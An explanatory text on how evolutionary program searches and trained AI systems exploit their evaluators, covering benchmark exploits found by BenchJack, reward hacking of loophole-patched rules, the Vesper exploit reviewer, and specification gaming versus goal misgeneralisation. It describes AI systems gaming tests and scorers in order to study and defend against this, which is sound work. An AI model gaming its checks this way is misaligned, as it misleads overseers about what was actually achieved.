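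If a circuit or robot can't adapt after delivery, its designer has to choose the range of conditions in advance. Thompson could specify a range for his chips because the manufacturer states their permitted temperatures and voltages. Nobody publishes an equivalent list for the floors, lighting and objects a household robot will encounter, so its designer has to estimate the range from experience and then check the finished robot in homes that weren't used in the search.

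## How do designers stop candidates from exploiting the evaluator itself?

Designers have to repair the evaluator to stop candidates from exploiting it, because varying the test conditions doesn't help. The cleaning robot that blocks the camera can do the same in any home with that camera. If a fault in the evaluator adds 3 points in each of ten homes, it also adds 3 points to the average.

### Repairing the sorting test

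The GenProg repair that always returned an empty list passed its test because the test checked only for neighbouring numbers in the wrong order, and an empty list has none. Running the test on more input lists would not have exposed the fault.

A stronger rule also requires every number to appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input. The table shows how both rules apply to the input 3, 1, 2.

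| Output | Neighbours in order? | Same items as the input? | Weak rule | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | yes, as there are none | no | accepts | rejects |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | no | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 2 | no | yes | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | accepts | accepts |

Counting how many times each number appears matters because a rule that only checked whether the same numbers appear somewhere would accept 1, 2, 2, 3. With counting, only the correct output can pass for any given list of numbers.

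The stronger rule still misses a program that changes the input. If a program empties the input list and returns an empty list, a test that reads the input afterwards will compare two empty lists and accept the result. To prevent this, the evaluator must save its own copy of the input before the program starts. The rule also doesn't cover lists that the test never supplies, so a program that can sort only three-number lists would pass a test that uses no others.

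Other designers use similar validity checks. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), an evolutionary search looks for programs that shorten text before a language model reads it. The evaluator rejects empty outputs, which would otherwise be the shortest, and any that aren't text or fall outside a target range of lengths. It then tests the remaining programs on a sixth of the samples, and only those that pass every stage get a score on the full training set.

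### Exact and interval arithmetic

Computers round most fractions, so evaluators often allow a small error when they check a condition. A search can exploit that allowance. One popular test problem is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that the evaluator in OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, allows errors of up to a millionth on this problem, while AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap.

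If two touching circles may overlap by a millionth, each radius can be half a millionth too large, which adds 0.000013 to the sum of 26 radii. ShinkaEvolve, another open-source search, beat AlphaEvolve's sum of 2.635863 by about 0.00012, so the allowed overlap could explain only a small part of the gain. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that shrinking every radius by a hundred-millionth made the packing pass AlphaEvolve's exact check. A new search that used the exact check throughout reached 2.635978, still above AlphaEvolve's sum, but it had to test more candidates.

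Exact arithmetic works with whole numbers or fractions and never rounds. When that isn't practical, an evaluator can use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards, so the true value must lie between them. Suppose two circles have radii that add up to 0.5. If the distance between their centres is between 0.50001 and 0.50003, they can't overlap. If it is between 0.49999 and 0.50001, they might, so the evaluator should reject the packing or recalculate with more digits.

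Intervals can also cover the gaps between test points, which AlphaEvolve's programs had exploited, because the evaluator can calculate limits for a whole stretch of a curve at once. These limits may be too wide to be useful. For *x* − *x*² with *x* between 0 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives limits of −1 and 1, but the true values run only from 0 to 0.25. Splitting the stretch into shorter pieces narrows the limits but takes more computing time.

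Requiring a guarantee can also lower the score. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. They estimated the volume of the best solid they found at 1.84 but could guarantee only 1.81, because they counted only the small cells they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole way. The guaranteed figure was still higher than their estimates for two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77. They had rejected standard geometry software partly because its errors built up over thousands of steps.

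For a problem about points in a plane, the designers avoided doubtful calculations by giving the worst possible score to any arrangement with two points very close together or three almost in a line. This may exclude some valid arrangements, but it prevents the search from exploiting rounding errors in those cases.

Neither kind of arithmetic can repair a wrong rule. The weak sorting test involves no rounding at all.

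### Keeping the scorer out of reach

A designer can run each candidate in a separate environment that contains the input but no answers or scoring code. The candidate returns its result as plain numbers or text. A scorer running elsewhere checks the format, then compares the result with its own copies of the input and the answers. The candidate therefore has no answer files to delete and can't return a list that misreports its own length.

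Isolating the scoring code stops candidates from altering it but doesn't correct its mistakes. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematical study that used AlphaEvolve, kept the scoring code fixed and let the search change only one marked block of the program. Some apparently perfect scores still came from weak tests or a defect in the scoring.

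Many tests of AI systems do not keep the evaluator separate from the candidate. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to score on a benchmark without doing its tasks. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks and reported 219 flaws. Most flaws affected a single task or every task in a benchmark. The most damaging included running the scorer in the candidate's environment and trusting results that the candidate could have changed.

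Answers are harder to protect when the evaluator has to interact with the candidate. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a language model that had access to it. The programs evolved questions that led the model to reveal the function. The researchers then limited the model to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This seemed to work better, but the model, chosen because it was cheap, often got harder questions wrong, and the final programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

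### Held-out tests and a second scorer

A search can't fit its candidates to tests it never uses. In another of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, the task was to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one uncovered cell in every row and column. The evaluator scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all of those sizes, but when the researchers tested one on every size, its results on the others were inconsistent.

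*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares evolved programs on hidden and unseen problems. *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026) evolves financial trading rules and uses sealed test periods to separate progress in the search from success on new market data.

Held-out tests are much less useful if the same faulty code scores them. An empty list would pass every held-out sorting test under the weak rule. A second scorer, written separately and preferably using a different method, can expose such a fault. In the problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues first calculated the covered area with a geometry program, then checked it by sampling many points and estimating the share that fell inside a triangle. An error in how the program merged overlapping shapes would be unlikely to affect the sampling in the same way.

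The second check can also come from outside the research group. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packings of 101 to 114 circles. Packomania, a public database of the best known packings, accepted them after independent verification.

Two scorers can still share a mistake, especially if both programmers worked from the same incomplete description. A second scorer is also less useful if the designer uses it to select candidates during the search. Selecting on the lower of the two scores would block any exploit that works on only one scorer. But the search could then favour candidates that exploit both, and the designer would have no independent check left.

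No finite set of tests can prove a general mathematical claim, so a mathematician still has to supply the proof. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) notes this limit of testing for its own AlphaEvolve results.

### Suspiciously good results

In some problems, a designer can work out in advance which scores are impossible. The 26 circles can't cover more than the square's area of 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. By a standard inequality, the square of a sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. The total of the radii is therefore at most

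√(26/π) ≈ 2.88

and the evaluator can safely reject any higher score. The best known total is only about 2.636, though, so an exploit that scored 2.7 would pass this check and look like a new record. Inspecting the highest scores by hand would catch it if the inspector understood the code. A false score of 2.5 would probably attract no attention.

### Vesper: a reviewer for every candidate

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary search in which one language-model agent rewrites a parent program and the evaluator scores the result. A separate agent then reads every candidate's code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Suspected exploits can't become parents. AlphaEvolve's critique agent, by contrast, reviews the experiment before the search begins.

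Vesper's settings could let one undetected exploit spread quickly. The search keeps five groups of up to five programs and picks 70% of parents from the top 20% by score, which in a full group is a single program. In runs without the reviewer, some false scores exceeded 10 billion. No valid packing can score above 2.88, so only another exploit could displace a program with such a false score from first place.

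Any offspring that kept the fault would also outrank every legitimate program. If a full group drops its lowest scorer, four such offspring would be enough to remove all the legitimate ones. The search copies top programs to neighbouring groups after every 50 candidates, which would spread the exploit.

The experiment used a 26-circle packing problem. Each condition had two runs and the same limit on how much text the models could process. In half the conditions, the agents could look up earlier attempts in a database. The table gives the average number of candidates, the average share flagged, and the best score after Ishibashi and colleagues removed all scores above 3.

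| Model writing the programs | Database | Candidates reviewed | Flagged | Best score with reviewer | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but these figures don't support that. With the impossible scores excluded, the runs without a reviewer did equally well or better. Exploits therefore didn't prevent those searches from finding an excellent packing, though they may have found it before the exploits spread. The reviewer's clearest benefit was that the system's top-scoring candidate was a real packing, but in this problem a simple score limit of 3 also removed the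 impossible scores. Reviewing also used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

They also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The weaker model's unreviewed runs contained no impossible scores, which fits that conclusion, but two models on one task provide little evidence of a general trend.

They report no error rates for the reviewer, so nobody knows how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected. Even a low miss rate could let an exploit through. Suppose a run produces 29 exploits and the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. It would flag about 26, the number in the first row, but it would have a 95% chance of missing at least one. If it had a 99% chance of catching each exploit, the chance of missing at least one would fall to about 25%.

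Results from other settings suggest that high detection rates are hard to achieve. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a language-model judge that was only 55.4% accurate at detecting malicious software repairs. In a fair test of Vesper's reviewer, people would label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged programs.

### Closing one loophole after another

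When designers find an exploit, they usually correct the evaluator and run the search again. Liu, Mou and colleagues automated this cycle for simulated social rules, such as those on airline tickets, in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write plans that score well under the rules. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a written rule to close it, and training resumed. They ran five sets of rules for 100 rounds.

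| Subject of the rules | Loopholes found | Rules added | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 0% |

Many of the added rules banned the wording of a plan but left open the loophole it used, so later plans complied with the new rules and still exploited it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the process doesn't stabilize.

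Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A running total of loopholes can never fall, so the rate of new discoveries would be more informative. The highest score for each set of rules also came in the first half of training, which suggests that the later loopholes were worth less. The 0% pass rates are ambiguous because the rules may have closed every loophole the model could find by then, or they may have become so restrictive that even plans that exploited no loophole failed.

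Wang and colleagues had more success with some of the benchmarks they audited. After one round of repairs, almost none of the original exploits still worked, but when BenchJack searched again, the number of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. These four already had good isolation and clear scoring rules. After up to three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack found no working exploits in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though a different auditor still might. Where the scorer shared the candidate's environment, repairs to the code were easy to get around, and Wang and colleagues say that such benchmarks need to be redesigned.

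A simple model helps to explain the difference. Suppose an evaluator starts with *N* loopholes, and each repair closes one but opens *r* new ones on average. If *r* is less than 1, closing them all takes about

*N* / (1 − *r*)

repairs. With 20 loopholes, that means 20 repairs if none creates a new problem, 40 if *r* is 0.5 and 200 if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected number never falls. A repair that only bans a phrase leaves the loophole open to other phrasings, so *r* is close to 1. Moving the scorer out of the candidate's reach can close many loopholes at once.

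Each repair to the evaluator requires another search and can make the evaluator reject correct solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in which at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions. After every repair, a designer can run a saved collection of past exploits and known good solutions to check that the exploits fail and the good solutions still pass.

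### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test gradually becomes part of the search if its results influence what the designer does next. The simplest case is using the test to pick the winner. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that help a language model interpret charts. The search ranks possible parents by training accuracy, but after 25 generations it returns the program that did best on the held-out data. That program's held-out score will tend to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

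If 25 programs all have a true accuracy of 70% and each answers 100 held-out questions, the best score will average about 79%, assuming the scores vary independently. To find the winner's true accuracy, the designer needs to test it on questions that weren't used to choose it.

Revising the evaluator has a similar effect, even if the search program never sees the held-out data. Suppose a designer runs a search, finds that the winner fails the held-out test, changes the fitness function and tries again. If each bad winner has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%, and the designer will probably stop at the first one that does.

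Failures on held-out tests still show the designer what to repair. But once a test has led to a repair, it should be grouped with the search's own tests, and the designer needs a new one for the final check. The designer can set aside several sets of tests at the start, use one after each major revision, and save the last until no further changes are planned.

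## Is the fault in the stated goal, in the test conditions, or is it no fault?

When a solution fails outside the setting where it evolved, the designer has to decide what went wrong before choosing a repair. The five-switch board set to 01011 gave 8 volts only while the motor ran. One engineer might blame the goal because it didn't require the board to work with the motor off. Another might say 8 volts was the right goal but the tests covered too few conditions. A third might see nothing to repair, because the board works on that bench and will stay there.

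### A goal that left something out

AI researchers call what the first engineer describes "specification gaming". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. A fuller goal would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the two blocks to line up.

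On this view, "works wherever people will use it" is one more missing requirement. Krakovna and colleagues' definition supports the first engineer because it counts the training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification. They describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They say the designers misspecified the task by making wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. Such assumptions, they say, usually involve details that never occurred to anyone, which is also true of the running motor.

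Under this reading, the designer is responsible for the test conditions as well as the stated goal, which is fair because the designer chose both. But if the specification includes all the test conditions, almost any failure in use counts as a misspecification, and the designer can't tell from that diagnosis which part to change.

### Correct scores from too few conditions

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) draws the distinction differently. It uses "specification gaming" for cases where some of the feedback is incorrect, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where the feedback is correct but fits several goals, and the system ends up with one that the designer didn't intend. The board did put out 8 volts when it scored 8, so the feedback was correct and this distinction favours the second engineer's view.

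One of their examples uses a plain search, with no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice by looking for weights that reproduce her past choices. Each flight's score is

score = *w*₁ × cost + *w*₂ × stops + *w*₃ × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The search returns 1, −5 and 2. In the table, the first six flights come from the example, and the last two are an added test.

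| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score, Alice's weights | Score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First trip, rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First trip, rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second trip, chosen | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second trip, rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second trip, rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
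| New trip | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| New trip | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick the right flight for both past trips, so both have perfect accuracy. On the new trip, the learned weights pick the expensive night flight. The accuracy scores were correct, but Alice had taken the only non-stop flight each time, so the two trips couldn't show what she thought of cost or darkness.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the same effect in the video game CoinRun. They rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The levels varied in other ways, so the program learned to handle many obstacles. When they moved the coin, the program usually ignored it and ran to the end.

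Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But in a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, the program kept relying on position until the cheese could appear across a fairly large area. A little variation is therefore sometimes enough, but not always. The experimenters also knew which feature to vary, unlike the engineer with the motor.

Much of the disagreement between the first two engineers is about which parts of the formula score = *s*(*m*(*b*(*x*, *e*))) count as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the evaluation setting *e*, while Shah and colleagues mean only the scoring rule. Inconsistent terminology makes this harder to see. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes goal misspecification largely to "under-specification", but Shah and colleagues use "underspecified" for the feedback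 that leads to goal misgeneralisation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also points out that both faults can occur together. The poison-avoiding networks are an example.

### Can an evolved circuit have the wrong goal?

An evolved circuit doesn't contain a description of any goal, which might seem to rule out goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues don't require one. Their definition applies if a system in a new setting

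- could still do the intended task, at most after some quick tuning,
- doesn't do it, and
- behaves as though it were doing some other task well.

The definition excludes systems that merely break. It is broad enough to include a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but instead detected snow, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

Langosco and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the behaviour must look more like an agent's than a device's. They take this test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it maximises. If both descriptions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

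*G* / (*G* + *D*)

*G* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and *D* is the same average over the possible rules. If *G* is 0.03 and *D* is 0.01, the probability is 75%.

A falling stone is clearly a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its curved path. A Go-playing network is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its connection weights. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

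Layzell's NOT gate stopped working without the oscilloscope, so neither definition covers it. The tone circuit is less clear because, on a heated chip, it still separated high frequencies from low ones, but the dividing range moved up. Shah and colleagues' definition might include this as success at a slightly different task. The stricter test probably wouldn't, because "high output after a short pulse, low after a long one" is a complete rule for a device.

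The poison-avoiding networks look more purposeful. If the order changed, they would presumably still eat after poison and refuse after food. But a rule that short could also describe a simple mechanism, and networks with almost no connections probably couldn't learn to remember individual foods with a little tuning.

For most evolved circuits, "it didn't generalise" is accurate enough. The narrower term is more useful for robots and programs with a wide range of skills, which can do more harm by acting competently than by breaking down. Shah and colleagues describe a program that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed it and scored far below a program that moved at random.

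### The case for fitting the setting

The third engineer can quote Krakovna and colleagues too. They say specification gaming is "a good sign" for someone developing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to meet the objective it was given. They also admit that there is no objective way to separate such tricks from admirable inventions.

That defends the search but doesn't show that anyone should want the result. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) give a reason in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*. Human designers can't keep track of the physics of every transistor, so they use a simplified model in which each transistor is either on or off. Real transistors pass through the states in between, so designers add a clock, or some local form of coordination, to let each part of the circuit settle before it affects the next. These rules keep the model accurate,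 but they exclude every circuit that uses the in-between behaviour. A search on real hardware measures what each circuit does, so it needs neither the model nor the rules.

They tested the argument on a robot 46 centimetres wide, with two sonars and two motors, that had to stay away from the walls of a small room. A conventional controller would use timers to measure the echoes, a central unit to choose the speeds, and further circuits to turn those speeds into motor pulses. The evolved controller turned echoes into motor pulses using 32 bits of memory and three one-bit storage elements, not counting the clock. The search set the clock's frequency and determined which signals used the clock.

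During evolution the real circuit drove the real wheels in the air, while a computer simulated the room. After 35 generations the robot avoided walls well, both in the simulation and on the floor of a real room. The experimenters then repeated the search with every signal clocked, and all three runs failed. With no signals clocked, three runs produced recognisable but much poorer wall-avoiders. Six runs on one small task are not many, but they directly compare evolution with and without the clocking constraint.

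In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues simulated 100 logic gates, gave each a fixed random delay of 1 to 5 nanoseconds, and searched for a network that would oscillate at 1 kHz. After 40 generations, the best network ran at about 4 kHz, roughly 4,500 times slower than the best of the first random networks, and was still improving. When they gave its gates new random delays, it did no better than a random circuit. They accept this limit, writing that use of the hardware's physical properties "must be traded against sensitivity to variations in them".

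Thompson also called his tone circuit highly efficient. It is considerably smaller than a conventional design limited to the same resources, but those resources exclude the clock or capacitor an engineer would normally add, so the practical saving is smaller than it looks.

### Senses that nobody planned

Bird and Layzell claim a benefit unrelated to size, which is that only an unconstrained physical system can acquire a new sense in the way that animals have. The bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, descend from bones that supported gills in fish and later formed part of the jaw. In a simulation, the programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor, so the search can use only the effects the programmer included.

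They know of two devices that did better: the evolved radio and a machine that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Whenever the dish responded to a stimulus as he wanted, he supplied more current, which let more threads grow. In about half a day he trained it to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He also made dishes that responded to magnetism and to acidity.

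Bird and Layzell concede that circuits that use very particular conditions don't always generalise well. They compare these circuits to organisms in stable environments, where an efficient specialist can thrive, and say that general solutions appear only in organisms whose surroundings vary greatly.

The point about simulation is sound, since a search can't discover radio waves in a program that leaves them out. It's less clear how much an engineer gains. Pask's ear did what he trained it to do, but the radio was an accident that nobody wanted, and an engineer who needs a sensor usually knows what it should detect. The comparison with organisms is also incomplete, because a species goes on reproducing and can adapt when its surroundings change, but a finished circuit in a product has no offspring. The analogy suits a device that keeps evolving in use better than one that an engineer evolves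 once and installs.

### Failures that a short test can't reveal

An engineer might agree with all of this and still refuse to use the circuit, even in a room where nothing changes, because some simple systems with feedback work normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently with no outside cause. An evolutionary search can easily miss this, because measuring candidates takes up most of its time, so designers keep each measurement short.

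Suppose a circuit fails at random, on average once every 1,000 hours. A five-second test has about one chance in 720,000 of catching a failure. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the test would have to run for about 3,000 hours, or 125 days. A test that long might be possible for the winning circuit, but not for every candidate.

A system can also cause the change itself. Shah and colleagues trained a program to collect apples in a simple game while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into them. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the program often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples than it could have. Programs trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes. Training had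 to include the period after the monsters were gone, but it didn't have to last as long as the final use.

Analysis can sometimes replace a long test. The tone circuit's analysts could conclude that its regular resets make slow drift very unlikely without knowing how it stores the length of a pulse. A designer can therefore establish limits on a circuit's behaviour without fully understanding it. The argument from resets holds only while pulses keep arriving, so it can't apply to Layzell's oscillators.

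For critical uses, the same analysts suggested surrounding a complex circuit with a simpler one that detects its failures and resets it to a safe state. The simpler circuit might be small enough to verify formally. But it can catch only failures that someone has defined, so the designer still needs to know how the evolved circuit is likely to fail.

### Restricting the search to well-behaved designs

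Designers can also apply some of the usual rules from the start, such as requiring a clock or forbidding feedback loops, and let the search arrange the parts within those limits. The on-or-off model then describes every candidate, so engineers can predict how the winner will behave on any chip that meets the manufacturer's specification. The search also has fewer designs to consider, and the designers may know that some of those designs can do the task.

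The failure of the fully clocked wall-avoiders shows that constraining circuits can keep evolution from finding a solution. Designs that people find easy to understand may be hard to reach through a series of small improvements. Bird and Layzell add that constraints make circuits more transparent but rule out the possible advantages of unconventional design, including new senses.

Restrictions can also speed up a search. When Stoica's group limited where a circuit's inputs could connect, gates that worked in chains evolved almost ten times faster. The effect probably depends on whether a restriction removes mostly bad candidates or also removes the intermediate designs that lead to good ones.

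Milder restrictions are also possible. Thompson and colleagues got their best wall-avoiders by letting the search choose which signals to clock. They also suggest an encoding that repeats the same small structure in several places on a chip, so that the structure has to work with the transistors in each place.

### When specificity is acceptable

A location-specific solution is acceptable if it will run on one device in stable conditions, or if repeating the search takes little time. Thompson and colleagues tested the second possibility by permanently fixing one bit of the wall-avoider's memory at the wrong value. The scores dropped, but after 10 more generations the best and average scores had returned to their earlier levels. With 30 candidates per generation and two minutes for each, as in most of the original search, 10 generations take about 10 hours.

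For the tone circuit, testing every candidate in ten conditions with one set of equipment would add about 130 days to the original search, whereas adapting the population to a new region took about seven hours. If adapting it to a new chip also took seven hours, the designer could do so for roughly 450 further chips before testing in ten conditions became the quicker option. Nobody has shown that seven hours would be enough for a different chip, and each later change in conditions could require another adjustment.

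For the five-switch board, it makes no practical difference whether the engineer blames the goal or the tests, because the fix in both cases is to score the board with the motor off.

The diagnosis matters when nobody can reproduce the missing condition. An engineer who blames only the narrow test conditions can't add ten years of operation to them, but one who considers the goal incomplete can add a requirement that stands in for those years, such as a rule that every input pulse must reset the circuit.

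Where the fault lies also matters when the designer is considering making the system more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what counts as a reward. A better world model should help if the system fails because it predicts the world badly, but could make matters worse if the reward model is biased, because the system would then plan more competently towards the wrong result.

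When the fault is a narrow sample, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every solution that fits the data and asking a person to decide when those solutions give different answers. The two sets of flight weights give different answers for the new trip, so the assistant could ask Alice. An evolutionary search already has a population to compare, and the boards 01011 and 11110 would behave differently as soon as the motor stopped. The method is weaker late in a search, when most of the population may be close relatives that depend on the same feature.

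A designer who decides there is no fault still has to maintain the conditions in which the solution evolved. A circuit diagram would not be enough to record those conditions for one of Layzell's oscillators.
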